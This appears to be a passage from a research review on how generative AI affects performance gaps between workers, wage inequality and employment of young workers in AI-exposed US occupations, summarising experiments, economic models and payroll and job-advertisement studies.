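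Anand and Idan's study is weaker evidence than the Argentine experiment. They describe skill with AI as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from behavior in another, so it is unclear what they measured. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, and nine dropped out of the group with it. Anand and Idan also measured what students had learned from AI, which may differ from what the same students could produce with it.

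AI can also help people do work that belongs to another occupation. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at IG Group, a British trading company. They asked 78 employees to plan and then write an investing article for the company's website, and randomly gave some of them a custom AI tool. The participants were web analysts, who normally write these articles; marketing specialists, whose work is related; and software developers and data scientists, whose work is not.

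Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the average grades out of 5:

| | Web analysts (12) | Marketing specialists (26) | Technology specialists (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the article | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing it | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

With AI, the analysts, marketers and technologists planned about equally well, and the marketers also wrote about as well as the analysts. The technologists' articles were about 13 percent worse. AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 to 22. The grades show the gap that remained with AI, not how far AI had narrowed it. The study had only 12 analysts, so small differences mean little.

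The gap remained in writing, which is surprising because Noy and Zhang found that AI narrowed the gap between writers. This is probably because the assignments in their study were self-contained, while a good article for IG's website depends on knowing the subject and the readers. The technologists could get a fluent draft as easily as anyone else, but they were less able to see what it lacked.

Studies of programmers disagree on whether AI helps less experienced people more. Cruces and colleagues cite two of them. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and by more among the less experienced. Daniotti and colleagues analyzed more than 160,000 developers and found gains concentrated among experienced programmers, with little benefit for people early in their careers.

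### Coding agents

All the tools discussed so far gave advice or drafts, and a person did the rest. An agent such as Claude Code does most of the work itself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

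A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's understanding of the task, from novice to expert. The rating did not depend on general programming skill, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. The model also judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests.

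In sessions with similar kinds of work, estimated value and subject matter, novices reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. Claude took about 12 actions in response to an expert's prompt and five in response to a novice's.

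Yet a background in software made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than the software group, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they more often confirm that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success. Few lawyers or salespeople could have written a working program unaided, so AI has probably narrowed this gap a great deal. Anthropic cannot measure by how much, because everyone in the data was using Claude.

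The company was studying its own product and did not assign users to be novices or experts. People outside software who try a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical of their occupations. In addition, the ratings of expertise and success overlap. One sign of expertise was what users asked Claude to verify, and one sign of success was that tests had passed. Someone who asks for tests could therefore score higher on both, even if the finished program is no better. The looser measure, which also counts partial success, depends less on such evidence and shows a smaller gap, with 77 percent for novices and 91 to 92 percent for the rest.

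### Who supplies the judgment

One way to reconcile these results is that gaps narrow when the tool supplies the judgment, and widen when the user has to specify the work and check it. The studies line up with this idea reasonably well:

| Study | What AI supplied | What the user had to supply | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Replies modeled on good agents' chats | A decision to send, edit or ignore them | Narrowed |
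| Noy and Zhang | A finished text | Very little | Narrowed |
| Cruces and colleagues | A diagnosis and a draft | Instructions and some editing | Mostly closed |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues | An outline and a draft | Knowledge of the subject and readers | Remained in writing, for technologists |
| Otis and colleagues | Business advice | A choice of which advice to follow | Widened |
| Anand and Idan | Explanations on request | Good questions and checks on the answers | Widened by skill with AI |

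The most direct support comes from a smaller comparison within Anand and Idan's experiment. Some beginners got ChatGPT alone, while others also got a roadmap of what to study and in what order, which left them less to specify themselves. The roadmap group averaged 45 percent on the exam, compared with 38 percent for the group without it, and their scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. Students who were bad at using AI seemed to benefit most. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. But the groups were small, and the improvement in the average was only weakly significant.

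Specifying a task and checking the AI's answers are different skills, and the evidence for each comes from different studies. In Kenya, stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions, so only their choice among the answers can explain the result. In Argentina and in the Claude Code data, people who did better also tended to give more precise instructions.

The need for checking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Noy and Zhang's participants could have checked ChatGPT's text, but they lost nothing by skipping this step because the text was good enough. At BCG, similar consultants used the same model for the shoe tasks and the brand task, but its answers were reliable only on the shoe tasks. Reliability may therefore be the better explanation, since the ability to judge an answer hardly matters when the first one is usually right. The brand task doesn't prove this, because the average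 score can fall without widening the gap between stronger and weaker consultants.

This explanation doesn't predict that the best support agents would get worse, as they did in both studies. It also implies that more expertise should always help a person direct an agent, but the Claude Code data show a large improvement from novice to intermediate and little after that. At IG, the marketers matched the specialists while the technologists did not. The Claude Code and IG results look more like a threshold, where people need to know enough to recognize a good result and further expertise adds little. AI could then narrow the gap between competent and excellent workers while leaving beginners behind.

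The explanation also came after the results, and researchers who already know that a gap widened can easily label the task as one that needed judgment. The studies differ in their models, participants and definitions of skill, which may be past performance, education, occupation or knowledge of the task. Cruces and colleagues point to a 2026 model by Benzell and Myers in which the effect depends on how workers' skills are correlated across tasks and on what the technology can do. For example, if people who draft well also check well, AI that drafts for everyone removes their advantage in drafting. If it also produces far more drafts that need checking, their skill at checking becomes more valuable. In such a model, inequality can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, as AI improves.

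None of these experiments gave people an agent that works for hours on its own. The Claude Code analysis covers only interactive sessions, typically with about four prompts, and excludes substantial automated use. Longer tasks could favor people who know the field, since a vague instruction can waste hours of work and there is more to check at the end. But an agent that asks about missing details and tests its own results takes over some of the judgment, which should help novices most. The five-point gap between software workers and everyone else did not change between October 2025 and April 2026, though both groups succeeded more often. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to novices and experts doing the same long task, then have people who know the field grade the results without knowing who produced them.

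## How changes in tasks become changes in wages

Even if AI closed every performance gap between people doing the same task, pay could still become more unequal. Suppose a call center employs five agents who each resolve 2 problems an hour and five who each resolve 3, for a total of 25 an hour. An AI assistant brings all ten up to 3.2. The gap is gone, but eight agents can now handle the same calls, so the center may let two go. The job has also become easier, so more people can apply for the eight remaining posts, and the center may be able to pay less.

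An experiment that counts resolved problems would miss both effects. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini accept the experimental results but doubt that they show much about inequality. The experiments give everyone the same task, while people in different jobs do different tasks. If AI makes well-paid office work far more productive and barely affects cleaning or cooking, the gap between those occupations can grow even as the gaps within each shrink.

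Colleagues also divide the work. A junior lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients. An experiment in which both write a memo with AI would show the junior lawyer catching up with the partner, but on a task the firm may soon give to AI. Experimenters can't observe a firm's decision to leave a post unfilled, because they hand out AI as a tool.

To include these effects, economists build models of how a change in tasks affects pay across the economy. Recent models differ even on whether AI will raise or lower wage inequality.

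### Two kinds of clerk

Expertise is scarce knowledge that a job requires. It raises a worker's output, and it also keeps out people who lack it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) uses this double role to explain why computers had opposite effects on two similar office jobs:

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Mostly simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly harder tasks, such as flagging items priced below government support levels |
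| What people still do | Solve problems and make decisions | Count, weigh and stock goods |
| US jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 538,000 to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their numbers rose by 175 percent. As Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement*, these opposite outcomes don't fit the usual account, in which automation pushes workers into less expert and worse-paid jobs. An exposure score would not have predicted them either, since both jobs were full of routine tasks.

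The model behind this explanation makes two main assumptions. Workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, because employers can't easily split those tasks up. For example, if workers and tasks are ranked from 0 to 100, only the top 40 percent of workers qualify for an occupation whose hardest task is at 60. If machines take over its tasks up to 50, the same people still qualify, but they produce more because machines do their easier work, and their pay rises.

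If machines then reach 60, only generic work remains, such as greeting customers, which nearly any adult can do. People who were previously unqualified can enter the occupation, and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. Workers can therefore gain from automation for years and then lose abruptly.

These rules explain the inventory clerks better than the accounting clerks. If accounting clerks already had to be able to solve the hard problems, removing the simple tasks doesn't disqualify anyone. In the model, employment in such an occupation stays steady and shrinks only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. But the number of accounting clerks fell outright. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this may be because firms need only so much accounting, and so need fewer clerks when each clerk is more productive. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that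 when the price falls, purchases grow by a larger percentage.

### Four decades of changing expertise

To test the idea on other occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary in task descriptions, so that the measure would not depend on pay or schooling. Specialists develop words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a task description full of uncommon words from one field probably describes expert work. "Elasticity" counts as expert because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is also uncommon but counts for less because it appears in many fields. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018. The measure works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions are vague ("prepare plans").

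They then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. Proofreaders, for example, no longer place proof and copy side by side on a reading board, so their remaining tasks require more expertise on average. Dispatchers no longer reroute telegraph and submarine cable circuits, so their remaining tasks require less.

In occupations whose expertise rose by an extra tenth of a standard deviation, pay grew about 2 percent more and employment grew about 5 percent less. Occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and about 14 percent more jobs. Extra tasks seem to raise demand for an occupation's workers, whereas extra expertise limits how many people can do the work.

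This helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine occupations without consistently lowering pay there. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine. Relative pay tended to rise in occupations where losing routine tasks would leave work that required more expertise, and to fall where the remaining work would require less.

The pattern is consistent, but changing expertise on its own accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson's estimates are also too imprecise to show whether pay changed for people already in the job or whether different people took it. When they look only at the loss of routine tasks, the employment result is clear only after they drop four occupations, including telephone operators, where employment collapsed. That exclusion calls for caution when considering whether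 AI might take over nearly all of a job.

### Productivity against entry

Machines can make a job easier to enter by taking over its hardest tasks, as they did for inventory clerks. AI can also help people with hard tasks that they still do themselves. A nurse practitioner with a good AI system might do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) adds this kind of help to the expertise framework and describes two opposing effects, in which AI raises pay by making workers more productive and lowers it by letting more people compete for the work.

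A standard demand curve shows what decides the race. For one occupation, with everything else in the economy unchanged,

$$\Delta \log w = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\Delta \log A \;-\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\Delta \log L,$$

where $w$ is the wage, $A$ is output per worker, $L$ is the number of workers, and $\sigma$ is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 30 percent and brings in 20 percent more workers. If $\sigma$ is 4, customers buy much more as the price falls, and pay rises by about 16 percent. If $\sigma$ is 1.57, the price has to fall further before customers buy all the extra output, and pay drops by about 2 percent.

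Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate 19,265 tasks on how much time AI would save and how much expertise each would require with and without it. They used the ratings to estimate time savings and the number of newly qualified workers in each occupation. The time savings rise almost steadily with the expertise an occupation requires. The number of newly qualified workers also rises at first, but drops sharply near the top. Few people are close to qualifying as surgeons, for example, even if AI makes surgery somewhat easier to learn.

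In the calibrated model, AI's effect on wages varies along the pay scale. Low-paid workers get little direct help from AI, but their pay rises somewhat as colleagues leave for better jobs and employers compete for those who stay. Workers in the upper middle become much more productive but face many new competitors. At the top, pay rises sharply because productivity grows and few newcomers arrive. Overall, inequality between occupations increases. As in the United States after 1987, the highest earners move further ahead of everyone else, but this time well-paid professionals face the most new competition, rather than clerks and machine operators.

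A second version of the model gives every move between occupations its own retraining cost, since a nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer. In this version, lower retraining costs alone reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 percent, but about a fifth of that reduction takes longer than nine years. Productivity gains can affect pay before people retrain, so pay gaps could widen first and narrow somewhat later.

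Some early evidence suggests that expertise matters for AI as it did for computers. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries. After the release of ChatGPT, advertised wages rose where the tasks left after automation required more expertise, but not where they required less. The ratings used for Hosseini and Lichtinger's own forecasts are harder to check, because those ratings describe how difficult a task would be with help that most workers do not yet have.

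### A model in which inequality falls

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also let AI raise productivity and make jobs easier to enter, but in their model inequality falls substantially. They replace the single scale of expertise with five skills: manual, math, social, technical and verbal. A worker who falls short of a task's requirement can still do it, only less well. Each shortfall multiplies the worker's output by

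$$e^{-0.044\,d^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of points by which the worker's skill falls short, on a scale from 1 to 7. They estimated the 0.044 from the wages and job histories of Americans in a survey that began in 1979.

Because the formula squares the shortfall, making a task easier helps the least skilled most. Suppose a report requires a verbal skill of 5, and AI lowers the requirement to 4:

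| Worker's verbal skill | Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 percent |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 percent |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None |

This is simplification, and it closely resembles the results of the customer support and writing experiments. Althoff and Reichardt combine it with automation and with augmentation, which in their model makes everyone faster at a task by the same percentage. They asked language models to rate all three for 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do 22 percent of tasks alone and saves workers about a quarter of their time on average. Where it lowers a skill requirement, the reduction is most often one point.

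In that scenario, the average wage rises by 28 percent and the 90–10 ratio falls by 24 percent. If a worker at the 90th percentile initially earned four times as much as one at the 10th, the ratio would fall to about three. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress. People at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing, so wages compress rather than polarize.

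Augmentation accounts for most of the increase in average pay and automation for some of it. Simplification slightly lowers average pay, because people build less skill when their tasks are easier, but it accounts for nearly all of the fall in inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt remove simplification and keep the other two effects, inequality rises slightly.

Simplification also makes pay and employment move in opposite directions, as they did for the two kinds of clerk. In the model, architecture, engineering and science gain the most employment and have the largest falls in average pay, because many more people can do the work. By contrast, AI can do all 12 of telemarketers' tasks, so their employment falls sharply and their relative pay hardly changes.

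Recent changes in radiologists' employment and pay resemble the simplification pattern. About two-thirds of American radiology departments use AI. Between 2016 and 2024, employment of radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent across all occupations, while their pay grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent across all occupations. This only weakly supports the model, since radiologists still need the same long training and AI did not suddenly let other people do their jobs.

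Job advertisements offer broader evidence. Althoff and Reichardt used a vocabulary measure like Autor and Thompson's and found that after 2022 the language of advertisements became less expert in occupations where the two researchers expected more simplification. The difference reached 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026, with no such trend before 2022. Employers may therefore be asking for less expertise in those jobs, though the wording of an advertisement doesn't show whom they hired.

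The model's main results assume that everyone uses AI at no cost. In another version, each worker's employer loses some output to training and reorganization when it adopts AI, so it does so only if the gains are larger. Althoff and Reichardt estimated these losses from how many people used AI at work in 2024. They range from 28 percent of a worker's output for the slowest learners to 22 percent for the fastest.

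With these adoption costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the average wage rises by only 0.3 percent. Since the average barely moves, any gains for low-paid workers have to come with losses for others. AI that mostly redistributes pay has very different political implications from AI that narrows inequality while making everyone better off. Althoff and Reichardt note that the costs are probably too high for the long run, because generative AI was new in 2024 and companies were still learning to use it.

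The model also has no unemployment. Displaced telemarketers pay a cost to switch occupations, but they always find a job, so the model can't show what happens if many of them search for work at once.

### Winners and losers in the same occupation

An occupation's average pay can rise while many of the people who worked in it end up worse off. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) shows how this happens when AI takes over some of a job's tasks and workers spend the freed time on the rest. When power looms arrived, for example, weavers kept their jobs for a long time but spent more of the day fixing mechanical problems and coordinating several looms.

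Consider an invented office where each clerk spends half the day on records and half on customers, and earns the average of what their work on each is worth:

| | Records, per hour | Customers, per hour | Pay before AI | Pay after AI takes over records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a clerk | $30 | $14 | $22 | $17, in a warehouse |
| Ben, a clerk | $14 | $30 | $22 | $30 |
| Carla, a shop assistant | $4 | $28 | $18, in the shop | $28, as a clerk |

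Ana would earn only $14 if she stayed, so she leaves for a warehouse job. Carla, who had been kept out of the office because she was bad at records, now takes a job there. Average pay for clerks rises from $22 to $29, but one of the two original clerks has lost nearly a quarter of her pay.

To measure how common such cases might be, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 categories and estimated how workers' skills vary across them. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, for example, they can infer the person's coding skill from the engineering wage, then use the economist's wage to help infer writing skill. Occupations normally bundle different kinds of tasks. A single category takes up more than half of working time in only 2 percent of occupations.

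They then had language models automate the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as most exposed, which were mostly information processing. As in the example, average pay in the most exposed occupations rises. Clerks who chose office work because they were good at processing information move to other jobs and lose a lot of pay. Clerks who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating colleagues stay and gain, but people who move in from other occupations gain the most. Earlier industrial robots changed the mix of skills within occupations less, so average pay was a better guide to what happened to individual workers.

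Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed. This isolates the effect of changing tasks, but it also means that people like Carla never push down pay for people like Ben. In Autor and Thompson's framework, that competition is the main reason easier entry lowers wages. The gains for newcomers and for those who stay are therefore likely to be smaller than in Freund and Mann's model.

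### Two centuries of patents

All these forecasts rely on ratings of what AI might do. Another approach is to estimate how earlier technologies affected jobs and apply the same relationship to AI. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) does this using patents issued since 1836 and US census employment data since 1850.

The study first had to establish what people did at work in years such as 1870, when no official descriptions existed. It used a language model with web search to list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, about 14 per occupation. It then compared the text of every task with the text of patents from the same period, and counted a task as exposed to an invention if their similarity was in the top 5 percent of all pairs. The exposure $x_j$ of task $j$ is the share of a period's patents that match it.

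They then calculated two numbers for an occupation with $J$ tasks:

$$m = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (x_j - m)^2.$$

The two measures are mean exposure, $m$, and concentration, $C$, which is higher when a few tasks account for most of the exposure. If an occupation has four tasks and 5 percent of patents match each of them, $m$ is 0.05 and $C$ is 0. If 20 percent match one task and none match the others, $m$ is still 0.05 but $C$ is 0.0075.

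High mean exposure across an occupation's tasks reduced its later employment growth. At the same mean exposure, occupations did better when their exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. For example, software that files expense reports would leave an economist more time for research, whereas automatic switching took over nearly everything telephone operators did.

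Inventors might target occupations that are already in trouble or short of workers. To limit this problem, Liu and colleagues also predicted each occupation's exposure from breakthroughs in other fields. Advances in information storage, for instance, led to better computers in the 1980s and 1990s but were not a response to conditions in the clerical labor market.

Their results move the start of technology-driven polarization back by decades. Middle-wage occupations were the most exposed after 1980, as the standard account holds, but the pattern probably began by the middle of the twentieth century, and there is some evidence of it in data for 1910 to 1960. It became stronger after 1980, when technology also accounted for more of it. If that is right, computers intensified a process that older machines had started, which makes it less surprising that economists who look only at computers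 disagree about the dates.

The kind of work that technology replaced changed over time. Exposure of manual tasks to technology reduced employment in every period. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job growth before computers and job losses after the 1960s. Exposure of interpersonal tasks, such as negotiating or caring for people, had no clear effect in any period. Over the whole twentieth century, technology favored occupations with better-educated workers, higher pay and a larger share of women.

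Liu and colleagues expect AI to bring a partial reversal, shifting demand toward occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often men. The forecast covers the next 5 to 10 years, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), a business school article about the study. It concerns relative demand, not the total number of jobs.

Demand falls for highly educated occupations relative to less educated ones, but it falls most for occupations with an average level of education. AI would then shrink the middle, as earlier computerization did, but would not repeat the growth at the top.

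Liu and colleagues' forecast depends on their assumption that AI will mostly take over cognitive tasks that need little prior experience, as machines once took over manual tasks. This assumption may be too narrow, since AI agents already complete long, skilled software tasks. If AI also takes over work that needs long experience, highly educated occupations could do worse than forecast.

Their historical measure also gives every task equal weight, even though some tasks are the reason an occupation exists. A translator might translate, email clients, send invoices and plan a schedule. AI that only translates would count as concentrated exposure, which is supposed to be relatively harmless, but it could remove most of the reason to hire a translator. The distinction between core and supporting tasks matters more for AI than for expense software because AI can do the core tasks of many office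 jobs.

The oldest results need particular caution. Official task descriptions began only in 1939, so there is no comparable source for checking the language model's lists for the nineteenth century. The relationship between exposure and employment also does not hold between 1880 and 1920, when the census changed many of its occupation definitions, so Liu and colleagues concentrate on the period after 1900.

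### Income from capital

AI could narrow the gap in wages while widening the gap in total income, because some households also earn money from shares. Suppose one household earns $30,000 in wages and another earns $120,000 in wages plus $40,000 from shares. AI then raises the lower wage to $36,000, leaves the higher wage unchanged and doubles the income from shares. The ratio of the higher wage to the lower one falls from 4 to 3.3, but the ratio of the households' total incomes rises from 5.3 to 5.6.

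Althoff and Reichardt leave out capital income, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If returns on capital rise faster than wages, people who own a lot of capital gain most. Building AI also has high fixed costs, which may concentrate profits in a few companies. But starting to use AI costs little, which could help small businesses compete with large ones.

In Autor and Thompson's model, the return on capital rises as automation spreads, because the same stock of machines has more tasks to do. This assumes the stock stays fixed, so a boom in data center construction would weaken the effect. Still, income could become more unequal even if wage gaps narrow.

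### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about what AI does to a task and what happens when more people can do the job:

| | What AI does | Who can enter exposed jobs | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt | Automates, speeds up and simplifies tasks | Many more people, which lowers relative pay | Wage inequality falls |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Saves most time in expert work and lowers requirements | More people, except near the top | Inequality between occupations rises |
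| Freund and Mann | Automates information processing | People without that skill, with no effect on prices | Workers in the same job win and lose |
| Liu and colleagues | Automates cognitive tasks that need little experience | No skill barriers | Demand shifts to less educated, lower-paid work |

The largest disagreement, over whether inequality rises or falls, depends heavily on simplification. Althoff and Reichardt also find that inequality rises slightly when they leave simplification out. When they include it, the result depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. They set that response at 1.57, based on earlier estimates. In the demand equation above, this value gives the number of workers almost twice as much influence on pay as productivity, so newcomers tend to lower pay by more than productivity gains raise it. A larger response would favor the highly paid occupations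 where AI saves the most time.

The two inequality results also use different measures. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare average pay between occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt also include pay differences within an occupation, where simplification has some of its strongest effects. The broader measure is more useful because Hunt and Nunn find that most of the growth in US wage inequality took place within occupations. It is also harder to forecast because it depends on each worker's skills.

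The models also differ on the simplest work. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation of AI, machines also improve at simple tasks, and low-paid workers lose. Low-paid workers mostly gain in the other models, which rely largely on ratings of language models and software. Acemoglu and Loebbing's assumption would be more realistic if robots became cheap and capable.

Agreement between these models would be weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use language models to rate or describe tasks and so could make the same errors.

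Researchers can use the models to interpret the data, provided that they examine pay and employment together. If AI mainly makes an occupation easier to enter, its employment should grow while its relative pay falls. If AI mainly removes the simple tasks, pay should rise while employment shrinks. If AI takes over most of the job, employment should fall without a rise in pay. If AI mainly makes workers more productive in work that customers want more of, pay and employment should both rise. Researchers can't tell from a fall in employment alone whether an occupation is becoming more expert, as accounting clerks' work did, or disappearing.

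## Young and junior workers in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

In the United States, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022 among workers in their early twenties, but not among older workers. Base pay has hardly changed for either group. Young people are finding it harder to get into these jobs, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because hiring was already slowing before ChatGPT came out.

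### The payroll figures

The most widely cited evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's records to track employment at a fixed set of firms from January 2021, and an August 2026 revision extends the figures to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, depending on the month.

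Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19 percent shortfall, because for every 100 young workers the exposed occupations employed at the start, they employed 89 at the end, instead of the 110 they would have employed had they grown like the rest.

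Only about half of that shortfall is a fall in employment in these occupations; the rest is growth in other occupations. The measure also counts some people twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and trains as an electrician instead lowers the figure for exposed occupations (89) and raises the figure for less exposed ones (110). Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent.

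Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall among young workers widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and 16 percent, using a different calculation.

Firms mostly reduced young people's employment by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose a job. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A wave of layoffs would have increased departures.

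The way people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand Claude whole tasks or work through them with it. In occupations with one standard deviation more automated use, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, but differed little for older workers. Collaborative use was associated with no clear change for young workers and about 2 points more growth for those aged 41 to 49.

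This is their most direct evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why interest rates would mainly hurt the jobs in which people delegate to Claude. But the labels describe conversations, not employers' decisions, and they date from 2025 and 2026, after the hiring slowdown had begun.

Base pay shows almost no change to match the fall in employment. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with AI exposure, so the average does not just reflect a change in who got hired. In the expertise models, a fall in employment without a rise in pay suggests that AI is taking over much of what young workers do, not only the simple parts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may instead be removing both expert and simple tasks, with opposite effects on pay, or that employers may be slow to adjust wages. Their data also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which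 matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores don't measure whether an employer uses AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares employers that adopted AI with those that did not. "Seniority-biased" technology lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. The May 2026 version of the paper uses LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at about 281,000 American firms, from 2015 to early 2025.

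The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. A keyword search reduced 199 million job advertisements to about 600,000, and a language model then picked out the 132,000 that described such a role. The resulting 10,433 adopters made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the employees.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. The junior decline was steepest in AI-exposed occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger also lined firms up by the date of the first advertisement that identified them as adopters. Junior employment started to fall about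 two quarters after that date and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters.

Here too, most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Firms that adopted AI hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than expected from the comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a cut of about 80 percent, but they seem to be dividing by the average for all firms, which is about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the cut was probably closer to 25 percent.

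These results look hard to reconcile with the experiments in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. If juniors become much better at their jobs, firms might be expected to hire more of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model has three effects:

- AI takes over some junior tasks, which reduces demand for juniors.
- Juniors get through their remaining tasks faster, so a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer of them.
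- Juniors become good enough to do some work that used to go to seniors, which increases demand for them.

Only the last effect favors juniors, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of it. In job advertisements from a sample of 1,000 firms, AI-exposed tasks became less common after 2022 in junior roles at firms that adopted AI, though the estimate is imprecise. Tasks typical of senior roles did not move into junior ones. But the model holds a firm's output fixed. A firm that grew because AI made it more productive might need more juniors.

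Adopters also differ from other firms in many ways. Nearly a quarter are in the information sector, compared with 6 percent of non-adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for trends in each industry and for anything that affects a whole firm at once, which rules out many alternative explanations. They can't rule out that firms stopped hiring juniors and advertised for AI specialists as part of a planned reorganization. Their results also don't measure how many junior jobs were lost nationwide, since people whom adopters turn away may find work at other firms.

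### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

The strongest objection to an AI explanation concerns timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that job advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their data come from an independent firm that collects advertisements. The order of events is awkward for anyone who blames ChatGPT:

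| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, starts raising interest rates, and advertisements for exposed jobs peak |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Businesses can build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| Summer 2023 | Interest rates stop rising |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies |

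Almost half of the employment decline that the payroll study first reported for software developers and customer service workers aged 22 to 25 had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it implausible that firms across the country had replaced junior staff with an unreliable chatbot within about six months. They blame interest rates, which rose by more than 5 percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations but under 2 percent in the least exposed.

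They also explain how a general hiring freeze could appear to single out young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody hires or fires anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25 percent, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because 100 people age into it and 100 age out. In their data, advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

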